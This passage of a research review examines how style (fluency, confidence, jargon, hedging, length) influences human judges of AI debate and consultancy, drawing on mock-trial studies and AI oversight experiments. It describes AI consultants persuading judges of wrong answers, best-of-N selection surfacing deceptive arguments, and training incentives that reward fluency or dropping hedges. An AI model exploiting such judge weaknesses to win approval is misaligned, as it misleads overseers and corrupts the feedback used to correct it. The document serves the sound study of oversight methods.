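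Two other results in the paper make this explanation less likely. Readers of the full stories could vote any suspect guilty, but of their votes against the two suspects in the debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 58% and 86% in the other two. The two pairs of stories therefore seem about equally hard, at least for people who read them in full. The six model judges, who also read the plain debates, were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 of 12 when that side spoke second, so the first speaker's case was not obviously stronger. People may well favour the first speaker, but researchers would need to run each debate in both orders to confirm it.

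Mock trials offer some support. As The Jury Expert recounts, Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) found that a long opening statement by the prosecutor led jurors to lean strongly towards guilt early and hold that view for the rest of the trial. But a long opening contains more material, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from length and how much from reaching the jurors first.

A developer can correct for speaking order more easily than for style. The debaters can write simultaneously, as in the debates by Khan's group, or the developer can show different judges the same transcript with the two sides in different orders and average the verdicts. The developer has no equally simple way to cancel out the effect of jargon that only one side uses.

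### Confident judges and judges who cited evidence

After choosing a side, the judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Across all the debates, 107 judges gave a 6 or a 7, and fewer than half of them were right. Confidence did not usefully predict accuracy at any level, but it slightly predicted choosing the side that used the rhetoric. Each extra point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of that choice, with an interval from no increase to 42%.

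With these judges, the UK AI Security Institute's idea of giving more weight to confident verdicts would not have improved accuracy and might have rewarded rhetoric more.

Experience did not help either. Judges who were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were less familiar. Having judged or taken part in debates before made no clear difference to accuracy.

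Of the judges who explained their choice, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this gap may reflect which story they read, but within the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Those 16 often focused on the colonel's pockets and overlooked the marks from Fiona's heels.

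Yet judges who relied on physical evidence were no less likely to choose the side that used rhetoric. In debates containing rhetoric, 31 of 45 such judges (69%) chose that side, compared with 62% of everyone who gave an explanation. Judges can evidently attend to the right kind of evidence and still favour the side that presents it more persuasively. Telling them to look for physical evidence might improve their accuracy without making them less sensitive to style.

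### Opposing experts in mock trials

In ordinary life, the closest parallel to an AI debate is probably a trial in which two experts disagree. The jurors cannot check the science themselves and have to decide which expert to believe.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of such a trial. A worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. His expert, a biochemist, testified in either plain or technical language. For example, he described various forms of liver disease in the plain version and spoke of "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis" in the technical one. The versions were almost the same length, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. The researchers also gave the biochemist either outstanding or modest credentials.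 The company's expert always spoke technically and had outstanding credentials.

The table gives the percentage of jurors who sided with the worker.

| Language of the worker's expert | Outstanding credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 91% | 64% |
| Plain | 64% | 83% |

Jargon raised the worker's chance of winning by 27 percentage points when the worker had outstanding credentials, but lowered it by 19 points when the credentials were modest. The two effects nearly cancel, so a researcher who varied only the jargon and averaged over credentials would have found almost no effect.

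Cooper and colleagues had expected credentials to matter more when jurors could not follow the testimony, in line with the elaboration likelihood model. They had not expected the less distinguished expert to persuade jurors so well with plain language. They speculate that jurors expect an eminent scientist to sound technical and are put off when he doesn't.

Each group had only 12 to 16 jurors. Judging by the reported percentages, the technical expert persuaded 11 of 12 jurors when he had outstanding credentials and about 10 of 16 when he had modest ones. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001, but an exact test on those counts gives about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer are stronger evidence. They averaged 96% with outstanding credentials and 49% with modest ones for technical testimony, and 53% and 70%, respectively, for plain testimony.

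If the pattern is real, experiments should test jargon and claimed expertise together, because an AI debater could claim whatever credentials make its jargon persuasive, unless the rules forbid it. The opponent's style may also matter. The worker's expert always faced a technical opponent, so his plain language may have made him stand out as the one jurors could understand. Liu's jargon-using debaters faced plain-spoken opponents, and the estimate, though uncertain, favours jargon.

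Authority cues can also count against a speaker. *The “Hired Gun” Effect* reports three experiments on expert testimony in which jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often. This was most likely when the testimony was complex. The jurors apparently took a long record of testifying as a sign of bias rather than expertise.

### Whether an opponent can help

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) describes a mock trial, also about PCBs and cancer, that included a response from the other side, which Liu's debates lacked. The researchers played a recording of the trial to 192 students. One expert presented a sound study and the other a flawed one with no control group. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the researchers varied which side had the sound study. We can therefore call a verdict right if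 it agrees with the better science.

Every student heard lawyers attack both experts over their qualifications, fees and record of testifying. Half also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. After deliberating in juries of six, the students who had heard about the flaws averaged 17.5 on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one), and the others averaged 16.5.

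That gain is small, but it came from trusting the weaker expert less. After deliberating, students who had heard about the flaws rated the weaker expert's credibility at 3.5 out of 6, compared with 4.4 among the others. They rated the stronger expert at 5.1, compared with 4.8, so the criticism had not made them suspicious of experts in general. Attacks on content may not always work this well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see the flaws in research.

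In the deliberations, when the students who favoured the better science spent more of their time on the experts' credentials and fees, and less on the research, their jury was more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that such points are easy to understand and persuade people who would not follow the scientific argument. An honest AI debater could likewise have an incentive to emphasise such points over the evidence.

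### Confident witnesses and lawyers

The mock-trial research on confidence is harder to apply to debate, because the experiments typically vary the manner of a single speaker.

In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* (2009), 299 students watched a film of an expert who testified that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In one version, the expert's voice quivered and he stumbled over his words. In another, he spoke steadily and was "reasonably certain". In a third, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said "I am certain". The students found the reasonably certain expert the most credible and the hesitant one the least.

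This only partly fits the confidence heuristic. However, the loud, fast delivery may have put the students off more than the words did, and written debates don't have that delivery. Credibility ratings can also be a poor guide to influence, as they were in Sah's weight-guessing study.

The students also said how likely they were to recommend a death sentence. Those who thought the expert more trustworthy and knowledgeable were more likely to recommend it, while their ratings of his confidence made no additional difference. His confidence could still have influenced their recommendations by making him seem better informed, since the students thought the hesitant expert less knowledgeable than the other two.

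An assertive manner seems to help lawyers as well. In *Effects of Attorney Presentation Style, Attorney Gender, and Juror Gender*, Hahn and Clayton (1996) showed 135 students a defence lawyer questioning a witness either aggressively or passively. The aggressive lawyers were more successful. Lawyers, like AI debaters, argue for an assigned side, but an aggressive lawyer may still seem to have the stronger case.

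Jurors have more reason to trust a confident eyewitness than debate judges have to trust a confident debater. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* concludes that a witness's initial confidence is a good sign of accuracy if investigators have followed the best procedures for identifying suspects. The initial statement matters because it comes before anyone has had much chance to influence the witness, whereas training can already have influenced a debater's tone.

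## Controlled experiments on people reading one AI answer

People who read a single AI answer find it more credible when it is fluent and miss more of its errors when it is assertive. Hedging lowers their trust, sometimes even when the answer is correct. But style isn't the only influence. In five experiments, people given wrong AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the researchers never varied the wording of the advice.

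These readers are in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, because nobody argues for the other side.

### Fluent and conversational answers

Communication scientists at Radboud University tested all four combinations of fluent or curt wording with correct or hallucinated (made up by the AI) content. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated a fluent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers.

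Everyone received an answer, so the experiment separates the effect of style from the effect of having an answer. The ratings for the fluent, wrong answer and the curt, correct one would also have matched if readers had ignored both wording and accuracy, but the university attributes the match to the fluent language. If that is right, fluency raised the system's credibility about as much as accuracy did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curt, wrong answer scores 3 out of 7 and that fluency and accuracy each add one point. The fluent, wrong answer and the curt, correct one then both score 4. Training on such ratings would reward a model as much for fluency as for accuracy, and fluency is probably easier to learn.

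Curt answers also tend to be shorter and less friendly than fluent ones. This contrast is much broader than the one between easy and hard colours in Reber and Schwarz's experiment, so the result doesn't show that ease of reading alone makes an answer credible. The ratings may also be a poor guide to what readers would do with the answer.

A conversational manner can have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with a chatbot that gave false health advice to 477 adults (the number comes from a Russian newspaper article, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026). *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong".

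Liao and Sundar explain this with a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment. A chatty system weakens this belief, so people become less wary of it. If so, experiments with human speakers, such as those on witnesses and financial advisors, may miss part of the effect, because the belief applies only to machines.

However, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors. Their study, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, varied the chatbot's etiquette while people took a difficult quiz. Politeness is different from chattiness, and perhaps a polite chatbot leaves people more room to disagree. A developer who wants to protect judges from a friendly tone would need to know which part of the tone misleads them.

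### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether assertive writing makes readers less likely to notice an answer's mistakes. They instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Because these instructions might also change the errors a model makes, the researchers labelled the errors themselves and compared the two sets of labels. The crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the writing was assertive.

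All the crowdworkers had a text to assess, so this effect also comes from style rather than from being shown an answer. It is more worrying than a higher credibility rating because Hosking's crowdworkers seem to have noticed less of the evidence. Their task was already to list errors, and assertiveness affected the errors they listed, so asking judges to list an answer's errors before giving a verdict may not protect them.

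### Hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a paper on language models' reluctance to express uncertainty, lists how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. Some of the phrases were:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
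| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "I would answer it's" as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", even though the first phrase doesn't indicate how certain the model is. A model that doesn't state its confidence may therefore still seem fairly confident.

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. So the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could be partly chance, but the gap between the hedged and the confident phrases is far too large to be explained by chance.

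Hedges this powerful reduce trust in correct answers as well as wrong ones. The table suggests that almost nobody will use a correct answer if the model introduces it with "I'm not completely sure".

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because people relied less on incorrect responses, although they still relied on some of them. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

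Kim's group compared hedged responses with unhedged ones, which separates the effect of the wording from the effect of seeing a response. The weaker result for impersonal hedges suggests that developers can't treat all expressions of doubt as interchangeable.

### Matching the hedge to the model's confidence

How much a hedge helps depends on which answers carry it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and readers accept 80% of unhedged answers and 20% of hedged ones. If the model hedges every answer, readers accept 12 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Hedging only the 40 wrong answers raises the number of correct answers accepted to 48, while the number of wrong ones stays at 8.

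| What the model hedges | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 60% |
| Everything | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 60% |
| 30 wrong answers and 10 correct ones | 42 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 75% |

Hedging everything changes only the readers' response bias. Selective hedging improves their sensitivity because the hedge now carries information.

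In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested selective hedging with 301 people. They first measured how confident a model was in each of its answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". Without seeing these probabilities, participants read the question and the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

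In the first set of experiments, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second set, another 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied. Each explanation opened with words expressing low, medium or high confidence and came in one of three lengths, which made nine versions.

The team looked at two gaps between people and models. Steyvers described the first, the calibration gap, as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025). The second, the discrimination gap, is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separate correct answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers considered only explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as a hedged explanation for an answer the model was unsure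 of.

Longer explanations also made participants more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. This fits the tentative result for verbosity in Liu's debates. Here too, the longer versions may have given more reasons, but extra reasons for a wrong answer don't help a judge.

Part of the overestimation may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions. They included many questions on which the models were unsure, to cover the range of model confidence evenly. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its multiple-choice questions, PaLM 2 on 50%, and GPT-4o on 63% of the trivia questions. A reader could expect an AI system to do better than this without being misled by its style. The choice of questions doesn't explain the differences between wordings or between lengths, because the participants in each experiment saw answers to the same set of questions.

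The results suggest a practical remedy for consultancy. A developer could read the model's confidence from its internal probabilities and automatically add a phrase that expresses it. Letting the model choose the phrase during training would be risky. If judges responded as the readers in *Relying on the Unreliable* did, they would teach the model to stop hedging. Automatic phrases avoid that incentive, but they help only if the model's internal probabilities still indicate how likely its answers are to be correct after training.

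### Having an answer at all

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) compared having an AI answer with not having one, whereas the experiments on wording all compared different versions of an answer. Its five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. They were all asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer.

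Some participants could also see advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that few people would have written about online, and the model got nearly all of them wrong. In Study 1a, participants could question the model live. In the next three experiments, they could ask to see one of three answers it had given earlier. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

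The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
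| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Participants with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. In the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some people must therefore have given the model's wrong answer to questions they would have answered correctly without it, so the advice did more than encourage guessing. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for those without it.

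### What payment changed

Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat less dependent on the advice. In Study 2, those who could consult the AI did so on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy and 5.4 when they weren't. In Study 3, which repeated the payment rule with every question, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Among people with AI advice, payment raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. Among people without AI, it improved accuracy only in Study 2.

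Payment did less to restore "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage people to decline, but less so when they had AI advice. In Study 2, payment had little effect with or without AI. In Study 3, it raised the rate of such answers by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, and the difference between those increases was well within chance.

The paid participants in Study 3 would have done better to decline every question. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI. The sums are small, and larger ones might have made people more careful. But Marcoccia's group also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and payment did not remove that pattern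 either.

### Whether fluency explains it

The experiments cannot show how much of this was due to style, because everyone with advice saw the model's ordinary wording, never a hedged or clumsy version of the same wrong answers. Long explanations were evidently not necessary, since the researchers had told the model to answer briefly. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they need to know less before responding. They also suggest that people may trust the AI, or may see less downside to committing to an answer when they have one to hand. Adding a hedge to the same advice for half of the participants would be a simple way to start separating these explanations.

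Marcoccia's group argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered these same questions correctly, except for one that they all failed. Someone used to good answers from an AI system could reasonably have expected another. The experiments show that access to bad advice was harmful, but they don't show that people were foolish to follow it.

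If any answer at all makes a judge more confident, correct and wrong answers benefit alike. Unlike a style cue, this effect creates no incentive in training to favour one style over another. It does create an incentive to answer rather than admit ignorance, because a guess may well win approval, while "I don't know" gives the judge nothing to accept.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

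Judges often know something about a model's record, which can make them defer to the model whatever its style. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) studied people who knew that a model was correct most of the time but not always. This is closer to ordinary use than the even split between correct and incorrect answers in most consultancy studies.

In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after talking to a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The half of participants who simply talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, so they would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

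A judge who always agrees with the model is useless for oversight, because correct and wrong answers earn the same reward. The judge's accuracy also rises as the model improves, even though the judge contributes nothing. To find out whether an oversight method works, a developer therefore has to compare its accuracy with the accuracy of always agreeing with the model, and with the accuracy of people working alone.

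Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference explains an earlier positive result. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people working with a language model did better on difficult questions than either did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia's group reanalysed the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 conversational turns, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. They also found that people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all.

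One explanation is that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This works only while people know things the model doesn't. The evidence is only suggestive, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. For questions about long stories, which people didn't have time to read in full, the number of turns made no significant difference.

The group's main experiment gave people a better chance to check the model's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each assessed answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated how likely each option was to be correct, then read a long answer from GPT-4 and researched it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

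Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The guidance brought no overall benefit, but the researchers designed the experiment to detect a gain of about four questions out of 48 and could have missed a smaller one. They interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. People who have read a plausible answer may look for signs that it is right.

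The researchers did not vary style in either experiment, so we don't know whether a curt or hesitant answer would have biased the search less. A long answer also gives a reader more to look up, and finding that most of its details are true could reassure the reader even if its conclusion is false.

Showing people the case for both answers helped somewhat. In the first experiment, the other half of the participants read the model's short arguments for each option before talking to it. They were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's 75%. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

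That improvement could matter even if the judge's overall accuracy stays below the model's. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of correct answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones, again with invented numbers. If the model is right 75% of the time, this judge is right 73% of the time, slightly less often than someone who always agrees with the model. But the judge now approves 84% of correct answers and only 60% of wrong ones, so training on its verdicts would favour correct answers.

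## Accuracy and error records from debate and consultancy studies

In four studies, human judges were right about ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. They accepted many of the wrong answers that consultants argued for, and often became more confident while doing so. None of the studies varied style, so they show its influence only indirectly. The researchers who read the wrong verdicts mostly blamed missing evidence, but their method could easily have overlooked style.

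### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues used human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, to stand in for more capable future AI systems. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so if half of the consultants argued for the correct answer, judges must have accepted about 88% of the correct answers. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted only 13% of the wrong answers, but also only 74% of the correct ones.

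Judges' sensitivity (d′) was 1.8 with GPT-4 and 1.4 with human consultants. Their response bias (c) differed more. They leaned towards rejecting the consultant's answer when the consultant was GPT-4 (0.24) and towards accepting it when the consultant was human (−0.46). A more polished style would produce this kind of shift, but the human consultants also quoted more than twice as much new text per round as GPT-4 did, so the judges may have been responding to real, if selective, evidence.

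Michael's judges also learned the correct answer right after each session. Like the people who received feedback in Sah's weight-guessing study, they may therefore have been less swayed by confidence than most oversight judges would be.

### Best-of-N selection

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and made them more persuasive without training them. Their main method, best-of-N selection, works like this:

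1. The debater writes N drafts of its next argument. In the main experiment with human judges, N was 16.
2. A second model, which has not read the story, estimates how likely each draft is to convince the judge.
3. The debater submits the draft with the highest estimate.

A consultant who blames the ferry's return on bad weather might write one draft that quotes the gale warning, another that describes the storm vividly, and a third that admits the log is unclear. Without access to the true reason the ferry turned back, the selecting model picks the draft it rates most convincing, whether because of a good quotation or an assured tone.

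Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts with these debaters and consultants. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% of the time in consultancies. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time in debates and 54% of the time in consultancies.

Khan's group compared many debaters and consultants, using different models and values of N, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Michael found a similar pattern. Using skilled people instead of GPT-4 as debaters and consultants raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant.

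### Why the two trends diverge

The log-odds model can explain the fall in judge accuracy in consultancy. Suppose the persuasiveness of a speaker's drafts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The most persuasive of 16 drafts is then on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 0.88. The earlier judge is right 73% of the time when the speakers are plain. With the selected draft, the judge is right 87% of the time when the consultant is right and 53% of the time when the consultant is wrong, for an average of 70%.

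In a debate, both sides gain 0.88 and the gains cancel, so the judge stays at 73%. Equal gains therefore explain why consultancy gets worse, but debate gets better only if selection helps the correct side more than the wrong one.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. One likely reason is that persuasive drafts often contain good evidence, and the correct side has more of it to find. Best-of-N debaters did use more verified quotations on average. The opponent also matters, because in the next round it can easily attack a draft that sounds impressive but says something false.

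A consultant has no opponent to rebut its arguments. Khan's group also point out that the models' original training had made them good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. Selection may have let consultants arguing for wrong answers find deceptive approaches that they would not normally use.

The rise in debate accuracy is encouraging but limited evidence about style. Accuracy rose most clearly with persuasiveness when the same model selected the drafts and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base selected the drafts, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly. The researchers also capped the length of arguments because their model judge had favoured longer ones, so debaters had little chance to win by writing more.

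The evidence on human judges comes from a comparison with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Both were less persuasive as consultants, and people judged their debates less accurately. But weaker models also choose worse quotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness. Results with human judges were similar for both weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other. This suggests that people and models find different things convincing.

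### What the researchers blamed for wrong verdicts

Both groups read the transcripts of the wrong verdicts and tagged each verdict with its apparent causes. A verdict could have several tags. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts with each of the main tags. A dash means the tag did not apply or the group did not use it.

| Apparent cause | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
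|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| The correct side used its evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The judge missed something in the transcript | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| A false intuition misled the judge | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% | – | – |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% | – | – |
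| The judge was too trusting | – | – | 14% | – |

On these figures, style caused few errors, but Michael's percentages are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, so 8% is two verdicts. The tag for superficial behaviour, which the team called "overweights honest debater style", also concerns style. If no verdict had both tags, style contributed to four of the 25 errors in consultancy and five of the 24 in debate.

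Khan's group studied more errors, 161 in all, but had no tag for style. The closest was "judge too trusting", which they used when a judge agreed with a wrong consultant "despite no plausible evidence". Something other than evidence must have convinced these judges, perhaps the consultant's manner, a general readiness to believe an AI system, or a hunch about the story.

### Why the tags may understate style

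The coders could see what a judge had read and written, but not what had influenced the judge. Khan's group relied partly on the judges' explanations of their verdicts. A judge who finds an argument easier to believe because it is fluent will probably cite its content to explain the verdict, and may sincerely think the content was the reason. In a survey of 16 of Khan's judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. That may be true, but people in Sah's study followed confident advisors more than their own ratings of the advisors' credibility would suggest, so such reports are weak evidence that style had no effect.

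Coders can also attribute an error caused by style to something else. Hosking's crowdworkers overlooked more factual mistakes when the writing was assertive. If a debate judge overlooked a mistake for the same reason, a coder would probably tag the verdict as inattentiveness. Sah's participants bought less feedback when their advisor sounded sure. A judge who asks a confident consultant fewer questions may never hear about the falling fuel pressure, and a coder would then record that the judge could not get the key evidence.

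The coders also did not examine correct verdicts, so the table omits cases in which a polished argument for the correct answer persuaded a judge who had ignored the evidence.

One of Khan's experiments suggests that the wording around the evidence affects a judge's accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own prose, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with prose alone, so adding prose to the quotations helped the wrong side. The experiment does not show how much of this effect came from persuasive style, because prose can also contain false claims and misleading interpretations.

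These results do not show that style was the main cause of the errors. Missing evidence is a good explanation for those in consultancy, because the judge has to ask for the decisive passage without knowing whether it exists. Even a judge unaffected by style would often fail to do this. To find out how many errors style caused, researchers would have to rewrite the transcripts in a plainer style and see whether the verdicts changed.

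### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in these early studies knew nothing about the stories, so they had few opinions to defend. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about it were true. GPT-4o was both debater and consultant, and could cite scientific sources.

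Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. Consultants still influenced judges, who switched answers in 71 of the 140 cases where they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Gains from consultants arguing for the right answer made up for most of these losses.

Judges accepted 84% of the correct answers and 63% of the wrong ones, calculated from the published breakdown. The table compares these judges with Michael's.

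| Consultant | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in Michael and colleagues | 74% | 13% | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| People, in Michael and colleagues | about 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4o, in Rahman and colleagues | 84% | 63% | 0.7 | −0.66 |

The judges, questions and rules differed between the studies, so we can't attribute the contrast to the consultants alone. But GPT-4o could clearly defend wrong answers, which GPT-4 had seemed too clumsy to do in 2023. Judges leaned strongly towards accepting whatever GPT-4o said. The theory predicts this when only one side can use a persuasive style, but we would also expect it if judges simply assumed that an AI system is usually right.

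Judges with mainstream beliefs were easier to mislead than sceptics. When judges began with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, those with mainstream beliefs switched in 46 of 76 cases and sceptics in 25 of 64. People who trust the scientific consensus may be readier to believe an argument that cites scientific sources. If so, the citations acted as an authority cue, but the experiment had no condition without citations to test this.

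Rahman and colleagues also asked two language models to identify the persuasion strategies in each exchange. The most common was to present conflicting evidence, which both models detected in about 67% of debates and roughly half of the consultancies. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare. These results don't show whether the speakers relied on style, because the published categories describe what an argument does, such as offering an alternative explanation, and not how confident, fluent or long it is.

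### Confidence without accuracy

In Rahman's study, consultancy also raised confidence among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, by 20.0% compared with 9.9% in debate.

The researchers summarised calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy, so consultancy judges would have scored better by always answering 50%. These scores are approximate because the judges, like Carro's, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 instead of stating a probability.

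Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debater and consultant. Their five experiments had 507 participants. After first answering a question on their own, 80 of them judged a consultancy on it and 92 judged an ordinary debate. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 49%. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

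The debate judges' initial accuracy happened to be well below 50%, so chance alone might explain some of their improvement. How often judges changed their minds is more informative. In debate, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Consultants moved judges about equally well in either direction, with 16 of 39 switching from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong.

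We can't tell how much of the extra confidence came from style. The consultants gave judges facts, reasons and replies to their questions, all of which could make them feel better informed. Marcoccia's participants became much more confident after seeing short answers that were nearly always wrong, so an impressive style may not have been necessary. If Carro's group had included a consultant who gave the same information hesitantly, the comparison would have shown how much the assured manner added.

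Using the judge's confidence as a reward would favour consultants who made judges surer without making them more accurate. This kind of reward is safer in debate, but still risky. In a larger pool of Carro's debate judges, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. But Liu's judges were no more accurate when they were more confident, perhaps because most of their debates contained rhetoric selected for its effect.

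Michael's judges fell between these extremes. In human debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Judges were overconfident near the top of the scale in every format. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debate and overconfident in consultancy.

### The ten-point gap

The gap between debate and consultancy is almost the same in all four studies with human judges, although the studies used different questions, speakers and judges.

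| Study | Speakers | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
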